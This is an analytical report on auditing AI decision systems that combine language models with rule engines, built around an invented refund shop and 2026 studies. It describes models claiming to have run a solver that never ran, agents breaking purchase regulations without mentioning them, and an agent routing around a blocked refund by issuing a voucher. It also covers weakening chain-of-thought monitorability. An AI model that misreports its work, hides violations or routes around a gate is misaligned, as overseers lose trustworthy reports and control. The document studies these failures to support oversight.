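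The scores may be low because models can judge some cases without reading the rule, such as one in which a hospital posts patients' records online. Sadhu and colleagues therefore picked out the cases that each model had judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2 to 5 percent of its total, and only six were common to all four. In these cases, swapping the rule changed 73 to 78 percent of the general-purpose models' verdicts and all of Llama-Guard's, giving scores of 0.73 to 1.00.

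The paper's summary overstates the evidence when it concludes that models track the rule closely in such cases. The researchers selected these cases because the verdict had changed when the rule was removed, and swapping in another rule also removes the right one. They calculated how often the verdicts would change if the original and altered verdicts were unrelated, given how often each model gave each answer. This chance rate was between 67 and 72 percent for the general-purpose models, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its own. For Llama-Guard it was 100 percent, so that model's perfect score is no evidence that it tracks the rule. Negation is a more demanding test because the model still has a rule on the right subject and has to detect that it now requires the opposite. Negating the rule changed between 33 and 52 percent of the general-purpose models' verdicts in the subset, and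 none of these models beat chance, though the numbers of cases were small.

Asking a model to quote the relevant clause before it answers would give the auditor something to read, but when Sadhu and colleagues tried this, no model's accuracy rose significantly. Qwen's fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where altering the rule had made no difference. There was little room for a large gain, since accuracy on those cases was already above 90 percent for the two models whose figures they break down. They also measured whether quoting made the verdicts more accurate, not whether it made them depend more on the rule. The result does show that a correct quotation beside a correct verdict is weak evidence that the quotation led to the verdict.

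The researchers also examined the four general-purpose models' activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. In each model, they found a direction in the activations that separates compliant from non-compliant cases. Altering the rule moved a case along this direction by 13 to 23 percent of its usual distance from zero. The researchers acknowledge that the rule may still have affected the activations elsewhere. Pushing the activations towards "compliant" didn't reliably improve the verdicts.

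The study's standard prompt seriously limits its main result because it cut every rule off after 300 characters, which is shorter than many single clauses. When the operative words came later, the prompt left them out, so deleting the rule removed little useful information. The results also depend on the kind of case. On a benchmark of confidentiality agreements, where the model has to compare a contract excerpt with a specific statement, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.318, almost four times its score on the main dataset.

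All five models are also old and small compared with the best systems of late 2026, so the scores don't measure what a current frontier model does. The method is easier to carry over to newer models than the scores are, because it requires only permission to run the system with an altered prompt, with no answer key or access to the model's internals. Sadhu and colleagues point to similar work on LPG, a 2026 safety filter, whose developers deleted the clause that a case violated and checked whether the verdict became "safe".

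Suppose the invented shop drops its rule engine, pastes the refund norm into a prompt and later lowers the limit from 200 to 100 euros. As a simpler test, an auditor could run past refunds of around 150 euros under both wordings. A rule engine would change its verdict on every such refund that was neither exempt nor approved. If the model's verdicts on those refunds don't change, it is not applying the new limit, however accurate it is overall.

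### Answers presented as a solver's output

A more elaborate product might have the language model translate a contract into logical formulas and then state what follows from them. A reader could easily mistake the output for a derivation because it contains formulas and a conclusion.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with the results of a real solver. The task was to decide whether a clause from a confidentiality agreement entails a given statement, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open. A clause entails a statement only if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false. For instance, one clause lets a recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This doesn't entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not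 state the purpose of the disclosure. Even trained people found such judgements hard, and the two annotators agreed on 81 percent of labels.

Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, translated the clauses and statements into formulas. The researchers then got two answers from the same formulas, one by running the solver Z3 and the other by prompting the model to classify the case "by running the solver".

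The model often reported an entailment or a contradiction where Z3, given the formulas, found the question open. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because it makes an informal judgement look like a formal result. The rate was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 15.3 percent, and highest for Qwen2.5-72B, at 52.5 percent, or 28.6 percent with Qwen's invalid inputs excluded.

The models may not have been able to run the solver. The paper describes no tool for executing code in this condition, and it describes the model as reasoning over the formulas itself. If the models had no such tool, they couldn't do what the prompt asked, and the accurate response would have been to say so. The result would then be poor evidence about models that have a solver and choose not to use it, but good evidence for the narrower point that a model's claim to have run a solver doesn't establish that anything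 ran.

The model's own answer was nonetheless more accurate than the solver's for all five models.

| Model | Model's answer from the formulas | Z3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3 gave correct answers for the formulas it received, but the models had often written formulas that left out part of the clause, or code that still wouldn't run after three rounds of repair. When a model judged the case itself, it could use the clause's wording to fill the gap. An organisation therefore has to choose between the model's own answer, which is more often right but unfaithful, and Z3's answer, which is faithful and comes with steps that somebody can check.

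The organisation doesn't have to choose the same way in every case. It can run both and send disagreements to a person. Wang and colleagues suggest refining this by having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question, and having a lawyer decide whether to accept them. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to say whether the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. Whatever the organisation chooses, it should log the solver's result from the host program that ran the solver, never from the model's description of that result.

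### What agents write about the rules they break

An agent usually writes something about its choice even when no solver or engine is involved, and an overseer may hope to catch violations by reading it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An employee wanted toner cartridges. The cheapest suppliers charged about $3,000 and had no environmental certificate, while the certified ones charged over $5,000 and delivered more slowly. The prompt included an instruction to watch costs and mentioned a state regulation on larger purchases.

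The rule clearly affected the choice of supplier in this experiment. When the prompt stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. Without a rule, there would have been little reason to pay almost double. These results probably differ from those of Sadhu and colleagues because the cases differ, since nothing about a toner order shows that the cheap supplier is prohibited.

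Other parts of the prompt also affected compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always complied under the strict wording, but its compliance rate fell to 34 percent when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally, with the same small fine and an employee pleading a deadline, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time.

Another language model then read the replies in 6,743 trials in which the agent had picked an uncertified supplier. The agent mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of these replies, often while openly overriding it. In the other 4 percent, the agent left out the regulation and recommended the supplier on price, quality or delivery alone. The share of replies that omitted the regulation ranged from 1.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 7.4 percent for Mistral Small, and was unrelated to how often a model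 complied. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which had the second-highest share, were both among the most compliant models.

The average of 96 percent is encouraging for catching violations, but when nobody pressed the agent to save money or hurry, between 7 and 27 percent of the violations were silent, depending on the model. When an employee applied pressure, the share was 5 percent or less, except that Mistral's was 8 percent when the prompt also contained an instruction to obey the law. An overseer who reads only the replies would therefore miss the largest share of violations in routine orders, which she is least likely to examine. Some of the counted violations also broke no rule, because one version of the prompt said that certification wasn't mandatory and the researchers still counted an uncertified supplier as non-compliance.

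A model can also mention a rule without explaining why it broke it. Okamoto and colleagues found that small fines and deadlines undermine compliance by running each version of the prompt 25 times and comparing the choices, not by reading the replies. When they added an instruction to follow the law regardless of what a user asks, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under pressure rose by 76 percentage points. Yet the instruction was cited in only 3.3 percent of the violations that still occurred, so someone reading those replies would rarely have learned that it existed.

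A trading experiment shows that the quality of an agent's explanations can also differ from the quality of its conduct. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and American shares with play money for about 30 days. In one arrangement, the agents had to obey hard limits, take softer preferences into account, and state which rules they had checked. A program tested the trades against the rules, and a language model graded the explanations for whether they covered the right rules and dealt properly with conflicts. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

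| Model | Followed the rules | Explained the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.612 | 0.511 |

DeepSeek followed the rules almost as well as Gemini, but its explanations were much worse. Many of its compliant decisions showed little sign of rule checking, and some relied on errors about what it owned. These trades complied partly by luck, and an auditor who saw only the trades would have no reason to suspect a problem. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke the limit on how much money could go into a single asset, and in many of those cases they had the rule right but the arithmetic wrong. A rule engine with access to the account would do that arithmetic correctly every time.

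The grades for explanation don't measure faithfulness. An agent could get full marks by listing every relevant rule after it had chosen a trade for some other reason. This hardly matters for compliance with the trading limits, because the checking program checked only the trades.

### Written reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. This text seems to supply the steps missing from the derivation, those between the customer's email and "product dangerous: yes". A shop could log it next to the rule firings. Its value as evidence depends on whether the model needs the text to reach the answer and whether it can shape the text to suit a reader.

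On both counts the text is becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The best model the institute had tested earlier reached about 6 minutes.

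A refund decision takes far less thought than that. A person can read a two-sentence email and decide whether a kettle is dangerous in a few seconds, so a model can almost certainly do it without writing out any steps. Because the model doesn't need the chain of thought to reach its answer, the chain of thought can leave out the real cause, though it may still describe the real process.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring evidence that frontier models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought. By November, the company's researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without text as they get better at predicting text. Training by trial and reward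 and training on text from other models can both make them better at controlling what they write. The researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies, but they expect chains of thought to become a weaker guide as models improve.

Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The training helped all three tested models whose chains of thought had become less useful to a monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed them. It also helped models without such damage. But a text can predict an answer without having produced it. A chain of thought that reads "the customer says dangerous, so yes" would perfectly predict the model's report in case 417, but the auditor would still have to change the customer's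 word and run the model again to find out whether it caused the report.

An auditor may not have the model's chain of thought. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of what AI vendors let their customers inspect, found that OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the full text. It also lists three settings for Anthropic's models, which return the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. The default for some of Anthropic's strongest models was nothing. A company whose vendor withholds the full reasoning can log at most a summary. In Anthropic's case, a language model writes that summary in a separate pass.

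## Wrong facts and wrongly encoded rules behind a valid derivation

The model's output describing the kettle in case 417 as dangerous was false, whatever caused it. Premise 2 requires that the recorded facts were true and that the encoding matched the norm. A rule engine checks neither and ensures only that each conclusion follows from its rules and recorded facts, so a valid derivation can still contain a false fact or a wrongly encoded rule.

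The log may hold the evidence against a false fact, but it may lack the information that would expose a faulty encoding.

### How reading errors add up

Case 417 depended on one model-supplied fact, but many decisions depend on several. Suppose the shop's rules used five: whether the product is dangerous, whether the customer has sent it back, whether she bought it for private use, whether she caused the damage, and whether she has already accepted a repair. If the model gets each fact right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, all five are right in 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent, of decisions. The other 14 percent rest on at least one false fact. With ten facts, that share is 26 percent. To keep it below 1 percent with five facts, the model would have to get each one right about 99.8 percent of the time.

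Errors may not be independent, because one confusing email can cause several. The share of decisions containing an error could be as low as 3 percent, if all the errors fell in the same cases, or as high as 15 percent, if no case contained more than one. The figure of 14 percent is therefore close to the worst case.

Some false facts don't change the verdict. The shop permits a refund of 150 euros whether or not the kettle is dangerous, and one of 450 euros if a supervisor has approved it. But if the shop later lowers its limit to 100 euros and reruns old cases, a false "dangerous: yes" in the 150-euro case will produce a wrong answer.

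### Quotes, second readers and referrals

A stored quote lets a person compare a fact with the text it is based on. Case 417 passed the host's search for the quote, and Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible wrong value can pass every measurable check. Their host also tests whether the reported value occurs in the quote. This works for names and amounts, but not for a judgement recorded as "yes", because that word won't appear in a customer's complaint.

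A genuine quote can also come from the wrong part of a message. For example, the model could quote "caught fire" from "my neighbour's kettle caught fire, mine only leaks". A quote check also can't find omissions. If a customer describes smoke and the model reports no danger, there is no quote to check, R2 does not fire, and R1 blocks a refund that the norm allows. An auditor can find this error only if the shop stored the whole message.

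Strict quote checks also reject true statements. When Handschuh and colleagues tested a small open model with 8 billion parameters, it extracted 60 percent of values correctly on its own but only 45 percent in the hybrid, because the rule rejected correct values whose quotes failed the check. The log records these rejections, so an auditor can see the loss.

A second safeguard is to ask several models, or one model several times. The catalogue's rules accept an answer when the responses agree, record the count when there is a majority, and treat a disagreement as "unclear". Two models that are each right 97 percent of the time would both be wrong in about one reading in a thousand, but again only if their errors were independent. Models trained on similar text may well misread the same sentence.

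Letting the model answer "unclear" keeps doubtful readings out of the derivation. A prompt that offered this option might have prevented the error in case 417. The option does not help when the model gives a wrong answer instead of "unclear".

Unclear cases can then go to a human reviewer, but she can catch errors only in the cases she receives, and she can also misread a document. If her screen shows "product dangerous: yes, quote found" but not the full message, she has little chance of doing better than the model.

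### Misread cases under correct tax rules

In tax law, researchers can measure errors in facts separately from errors in rules by using a set of tax rules that people encoded by hand. The set covers nine sections of the US federal tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and comes with 100 invented households whose tax a program must calculate. When people encode the households' circumstances by hand too, the rules give the right tax every time.

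*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three ways of calculating tax. In the first, a model calculated the tax itself. In the second, the model translated both the law and the case into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a Prolog engine calculated the tax. In the third, the engine used the hand-written rules and the model translated only the case, with five similar cases as examples. An answer counted as right if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run, the system gave no answer. The table shows the number of right, wrong and missing answers out of 100.

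| Model | Model alone | Model writes rules and facts | Hand-written rules, model supplies facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

The rules in the last column were correct, so every wrong answer there came from the translation of the case. GPT-4.1 gave 95 answers in that column, and 8 were wrong tax bills with valid derivations. When it also wrote the rules, 31 of its 70 answers were wrong. Bad rules may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4.1 also had no worked examples when it wrote the rules. For o3, the hand-written rules made little difference to the number of wrong answers, which suggests that most of its errors were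 in the facts.

Jurayj and colleagues also tested a second reading by running the third arrangement twice and accepting an answer only if both runs agreed. GPT-4.1's wrong answers fell from 8 to 5, and its right answers fell from 87 to 81. If errors in the two runs were independent, fewer than one case in a hundred should have gone wrong in both, so the model clearly repeated some of its mistakes. A second reading by a different method caught more errors. When the hybrid's answer had to match one that GPT-4.1 had calculated directly, no wrong answers remained, but the system answered only 47 cases.

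To measure the harm errors do as well as their number, Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of each system by adding overpaid tax, a 20 percent penalty on large underpayments, and 270 dollars for each case that a person had to take over. A single GPT-4.1 run with hand-written rules cost about 248 dollars per household on average, though with a very wide margin of error. Requiring two runs to agree reduced this to about 40 dollars, nearly all of it for cases referred to a person. A few expensive mistakes probably caused most of the original cost.

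In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with twelve models, several of them newer. With the hand-written rules, which were all correct, the models' translations led to the right tax in 72 to 87.5 percent of cases, so even the best hybrids failed on one household in eight.

All twelve models calculated tax better with the rule engine, but did better without it on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section of the law applies to someone. Some of their success without it may come from memory, because tests suggested that many of the models had seen the cases in training. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in both the law and the cases, GPT-5 without the engine fell from 98 to 73 percent on the yes-or-no questions that needed arithmetic. With the engine, it stayed at 95 percent. Most of the other models were also stable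 with the engine, though GPT-4o fell from 92 to 80 percent.

This is good evidence that a rule engine handles changes to the numbers in a law better. However, the error rate was substantial even with correct rules, and real tax law is harder to translate than these edited sections.

### When the extra step pays

A hybrid system can make errors when it translates text into facts, a step that a model working alone does not need. Whether this added risk is worthwhile depends on how much the rules contribute. Handschuh and colleagues measured that contribution in studies with designs fixed in advance, and in several of them a model alone did as well as the hybrid.

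In one, a system conducted an invented intake conversation and applied a protocol to the answers. In conversations of up to 48 questions, a model with the rules in its prompt decided at least 58 of 60 cases correctly and the hybrid system decided all 60 correctly, a difference too small to be meaningful. The model decided only 39 of 60 cases correctly at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe. The hybrid system made no errors in 770 runs.

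The model alone was also the better choice for easy documents. On a clean review of five documents, it was right in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents against the hybrid's 0.72 and in a third of the time. On a collection of 100 agreements, it handled single decisions well, but in six attempts at a low reasoning setting it never produced a complete list, such as one of every agreement that lacks a signature. The hybrid, whose rules compiled the lists from extracted facts, answered all ten of its questions correctly. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, and the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid would become cheaper after about 36 questions.

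The hybrid also helped a weaker model without a reasoning stage. That model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly on its own and all 30 in the hybrid.

Handschuh and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid when the rules are many, the answer covers many objects, the model is weak or cheap, some actions must never happen, or people must check a rule change before it takes effect. They also recommend one whenever a decision needs a proof or an audit trail. That last condition is a requirement, not a measured benefit, because a hybrid that misreads its documents will still meet it with a proof of the wrong conclusion. The engine's creators took the measurements themselves, mostly with synthetic conversations and one family of models, so the perfect scores are probably better evidence of how well the system applies rules than of how well it reads difficult emails.

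### A rule that omits a condition

Suppose the shop finds that customers are keeping products they describe as dangerous. It amends the norm so that a refund above 200 euros needs a supervisor's approval unless the product is dangerous and the customer has returned it. Whoever updates the encoding overlooks the new condition, so R2 still exempts every product that the record marks as dangerous.

In case 502, a customer wants 300 euros back for a kettle and writes that "flames came out of the base". The model reports the danger, the quote check succeeds, R2 fires, and the shop pays. This time every recorded fact is true, but the shop has breached its norm because the customer kept the kettle and no supervisor approved the refund.

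An auditor can see the mistake in case 417 from the stored quote, but she can't see the one in case 502 from its entry, which has no field for returned products. The shop records only the facts that its rules use, and no rule covers returns. Rerunning case 502 gives the same verdict, and every later case of the same kind gets it too. She can find the fault only by comparing R2 with the norm, and she then needs the warehouse's records to see which refunds it affected.

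Translators can also add conditions that a text does not contain. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with a solver's on confidentiality agreements and found that the models introduced assumptions the contracts did not state. If R2 wrongly required a receipt, some customers with dangerous kettles would have to wait for a supervisor, and they might complain. Customers are unlikely to complain about an easy refund, so the omission in R2 could go unnoticed for much longer.

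### Perfect execution of nested exceptions

A rule engine is well suited to rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions, because a language model can lose track of which one prevails. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this on 225 invented cases. In the hardest group, a fictional law requires spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, orbital missions cancel that exemption, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless.

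In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model got all 70 answers wrong. One of its repeated errors was rejecting a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. In April, the model got 67 of the 68 cases right under the same name and with the same prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right in March, as did Claude Opus 4.7 in April.

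These shifts also matter for facts supplied by a model. An entry that lists "refund model 3.1" may not identify a fixed behaviour if the vendor can change the model without renaming it.

The rule engine was bound to get all 225 cases right, because people had written the rules and supplied the facts as ready-made values, and an answer counted as right if it agreed with those rules. The test therefore didn't check whether the rules matched their source text or the values matched the facts. One of the researchers, who is not a lawyer, wrote the construction insurance cases and their expected outcomes, and no insurance professional checked them. If he had misunderstood the clauses, the engine would still have scored 100 percent. Simpson and colleagues, whose company makes the engine, acknowledge that a wrongly formalised rule yields "incorrect but deterministic results".

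They also ran a more realistic test on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. A model drafted the rules from each task's description, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts. The hybrid was right in 900 cases, compared with 871 for Sonnet alone and 879 for Opus 4.7 alone. The engine applies its rules without error, so the 49 mistakes came from the drafted rules or the extracted facts, unless some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

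Forty-six of these mistakes were in six tasks that mostly ask one question about one clause, such as whether a contract fixes the damages for a breach. In these tasks, the engine does little more than pass on the model's yes or no. The researchers picked the six tasks at random, and the hybrid's lead over the two Claude models on them was small enough to be due to chance.

On the other three tasks, whose rules have several conditions, the hybrid made 3 errors in 99 cases, compared with 24 for Sonnet and 11 for Opus. Simpson and colleagues had chosen these tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while refining the guidance for its rules. The result fits the tax studies, where the engine also helps most when the hard part is combining conditions.

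### Contract rules that had to fire once

*PolicyGuard*, a system that reviews documents against an organisation's policies, was used to test both translations together on real contracts. The test applied 95 guidelines from a company's playbook to five confidentiality agreements, giving 475 decisions for the company's legal team to verify. With GPT-4.1 reading the clauses, the system was right in 93.4 percent of them, compared with 75.8 percent for GPT-4.1 with the guidelines in its prompt. The F1 score for violations, which balances missed violations against false alarms, is more informative than accuracy here, because most clauses comply and a program that always answered "compliant" would have been right 86.5 percent of the time. PolicyGuard's F1 score was 73.7 out of 100, while prompting reached at most 42.9.

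A solver applies the rules, so the errors in the remaining 6.6 percent of decisions must come from finding the wrong passage, misreading a passage, or having a faulty rule. Repeating the runs would not expose most of these errors. Over ten runs, 97.0 percent of decisions came out the same every time, but only 92.1 percent were right every time, so about 4.9 percent, or some 23 decisions, were wrong in the same way all ten times.

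The developers tested each rule on one passage that violated it, and had a model repair the rule or its questions if the violation went undetected. This test ensures that a rule can catch a violation, but not that it leaves compliant text unflagged. If a guideline allowed a long confidentiality period for trade secrets and the rule omitted that exception, the rule would still catch the test passage, but it would also flag every acceptable trade-secret clause with a long period.

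Before encoding a guideline, *PolicyGuard* also has a model rewrite it to state the underlying problem. Adding the rewritten rule to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 percent, nearly half of the full system's gain. But the rule engine then applies a model's interpretation of the policy, so an auditor has to compare that interpretation with what the company wrote.

### Translating an encoding back into words

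Few lawyers can read logical formulas, and a large body of law has too many rules for specialists to check each one by hand. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose an automatic check that needs no correct encoding to compare with. Applied to the shop's amended norm, it could go as follows:

1. A model encodes the norm but drops the condition about returns: "exempt if dangerous".
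2. In a separate call, a model translates the encoding back into English: "A refund is exempt if the product is dangerous."
3. A model encodes that sentence: "exempt if dangerous".
4. A solver looks for any case in which the two encodings would give different results, and finds none.

The check passes even though R2 is wrong. The solver compares the first encoding with the second, which is derived from the first, so nothing after step 1 could restore the lost condition. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat agreement between the encodings as necessary but not sufficient.

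The method is better at catching encodings that change meaning when translated back. Amrollahi and colleagues tested it on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the two encodings agreed for 45 to 67 percent of rules, depending on the model and the body of law. When they disagreed, a model looked for the first faulty step, repaired it and reran the later ones, up to three times. Agreement rose to between 79 and 86 percent, and to above 90 percent when Claude diagnosed GPT's errors.

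Agreement is some evidence that an encoding is right. A separate language tool compared each original rule with its English back-translation and found serious drift in 16 percent of the rules that agreed and 29 percent of those that didn't. The tool is unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers also judged 25 encodings without knowing their results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. These figures are rough because they come from few cases and one judge, but they suggest that many failures are false alarms, which a person would have to review.

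Exceptions were among the rules that no method could repair. When translating the rule back into English, the model turned the exception into a positive requirement, and the next step encoded the opposite of the original. Amrollahi and colleagues also encoded each rule in isolation, although statutes often define a term in one section and use it in another.

Comparing the encoding directly with the norm may work better than a round-trip check. *claimcheck* (2026), which studies whether formal specifications match their descriptions, cites a test in which a round-trip check accepted all 60 correct originals but rejected only 40 to 70 percent of the wrong versions, depending on the kind of error. It also cites a study of mathematical statements in which a round-trip check had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for a model given both texts.

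*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind for software. It checks clause by clause whether each part of the text has a counterpart in the formula, and whether each part of the formula has one in the text. A check like this could catch the fault in R2, because R2 has no counterpart for "the customer has returned it".

### Expert sign-off

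A person can make the final comparison between a rule and its source. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system for rules about who may use which data. The system stores each rule with the identifier of the sentence it came from. A model translates each rule back into English and compares it with that sentence, while other checks look for signs of misreading. A person reviews the flagged rules and accepts or corrects the draft before the system enforces anything. The identifiers let the reviewer, and later an auditor, compare each rule with its source. But the reviewer may never look at a faulty rule if the checks don't flag it.

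Experts can also approve a rule by its results. Simpson and colleagues have specialists write test cases with expected outcomes, and a set of rules must pass all of them before anyone uses it. The team reruns the cases after each change. Handschuh and colleagues ran their drafting procedure five times on one policy sentence and kept six test cases hidden from the model. Three of the first drafts passed all six, and the other two did so after one repair. The researchers warn that a draft can pass every case and still be wrong in a situation that no case covers.

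Whether testing exposes the error in R2 depends on the cases chosen. The rule passes a test with a dangerous kettle that the customer has returned, but fails one with a dangerous kettle that she has kept. A good test set therefore includes, for each condition in the norm, a case in which only that condition is missing. Whoever writes the test set must work from the norm, because someone who starts from R2 will not think of returns.

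Automatic checks of a rule's structure cannot detect that R2 is missing its second condition, because the rule is still well formed without it. They do catch other faults. When Handschuh and colleagues planted errors in sets of rules, such checks found every structural error, including unreachable rules, which can never fire. Models reviewing the equivalent code or prompts found an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 sets with 64 rules.

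### One correction for every case

Defenders of explicit rules can reply that a wrong rule is at least in one place. Once someone finds the fault, the shop adds the condition to R2, and every later refund follows the amended rule.

Some evidence supports this reply. Simpson and colleagues tried to correct Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes on the spacecraft law by prompting it to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from 7 to 4, but the model also admitted 20 people who did not qualify, and its accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 percent. Handschuh and colleagues report that a change to encoded rules on air passengers' rights fixed all six failing cases. Six is a small number, but the team could rerun its other cases and see that the change had broken none of them. Correcting a fact supplied by the model does not have this advantage. Changing "dangerous" to "no" in case 417 settles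 that refund, but the model could still make the same mistake about another ugly kettle.

The weak point of the reply is that someone has to find the error first. Until somebody compares R2 with the norm, the shop makes the same mistake every time, with true facts and valid derivations, and the customers who benefit have no reason to report it. The log does little to reveal the error, which someone is more likely to find by reading the rule and running a well-chosen test case.

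Afterwards, the shop can use the log to list every refund above 200 euros for which R2 fired without a supervisor's approval, and check only those against the warehouse's records. The list is less useful if R2 has an unnecessary condition, because the rule then fails to fire for the customers it should have helped. The shop would have to search the refunds that R1 blocked and reread those customers' messages.

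## Whether the verdict controls the action and is truthfully reported

Premise 3 requires that the engine's verdict decide what happens to the money and that the customer hear what the verdict was. True facts and a correct encoding don't guarantee either, because the verdict's effect depends on how the shop has connected its software, and what the customer hears usually depends on a language model.

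### What a gate has to cover

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) says that a gate controls an agent's actions only if every relevant action reaches the gate before it has any outside effect, and the facts the gate receives describe events faithfully. In computer security, the first condition is called complete mediation, a principle that goes back to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gate.

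Most agents can act in more than one way. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and work out which ones a control can check from each position in the system.

| Position of the control | Routes it always checks | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of tools that the agent reaches over the web | 1 of 15 | The full request |
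| Gateway that all tool servers must use | 3 of 15 | The full request |
| Permission system inside the agent's own software | 5 of 15 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 of 15 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool or the session |

Five routes bypass every control outside the kernel, including a background process that keeps running after the call that started it has ended. The kernel can detect most of what happens but can interpret little of it. For instance, it could detect a connection to the payment provider but not that the agent was refunding 450 euros.

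The figures in the table come from analysing the designs, and real products can fall short of them. Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions, covering four of the routes, and compared each control's records with what a separate sensor observed in the kernel. When a gateway and the agent's own permission system were combined, all seven tool calls got a verdict, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections, took effect without one. The kernel-level control that *ActPlane* (2026) describes checked only seven of the 15 actions. It missed every tool call, because it had nothing installed at the points those calls passed through.

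Designers can overestimate how much their systems cover. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate built into an operating system and originally claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths. A later count found only 59 paths, 43 of them covered by the gate, and the author withdrew the claim.

### A voucher instead of a refund

In case 611, a customer wants 450 euros back for a kettle because she dislikes the colour. The kettle is safe and no supervisor has approved a refund. The agent proposes one anyway, R1 fires, and the gate blocks the refund. The agent then issues a 450-euro voucher through a tool that the marketing team set up for birthday gifts. The shop's policy counts a voucher given in place of money as a refund, so the shop has breached its norm.

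The gate's log has only one entry for this case, which records a refund of 450 euros as forbidden under R1 and not paid. An auditor who reads it will conclude that the rule worked. The agent may not have been trying to evade anything, because designers want it to look for another solution after a refusal.

This could have happened in two ways. If the voucher tool isn't connected to the gate, the engine never receives the request. If the tool is connected but R1 mentions only refunds, the engine permits the voucher because no rule forbids it, and the log gains a second entry that looks just as compliant. A gateway that refuses everything without a matching "permit" rule, as AWS's does, would have stopped the voucher in the second case but not in the first.

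*Metis* (2026) describes a system for controlling software agents. It draws on a study of the permission gate in the coding agent Claude Code to conclude that tools with equivalent effects can face different checks, so a gate has to report which effects it covers. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes its coverage in general terms, stating that its guarantee excludes any action that bypasses its instrumented components.

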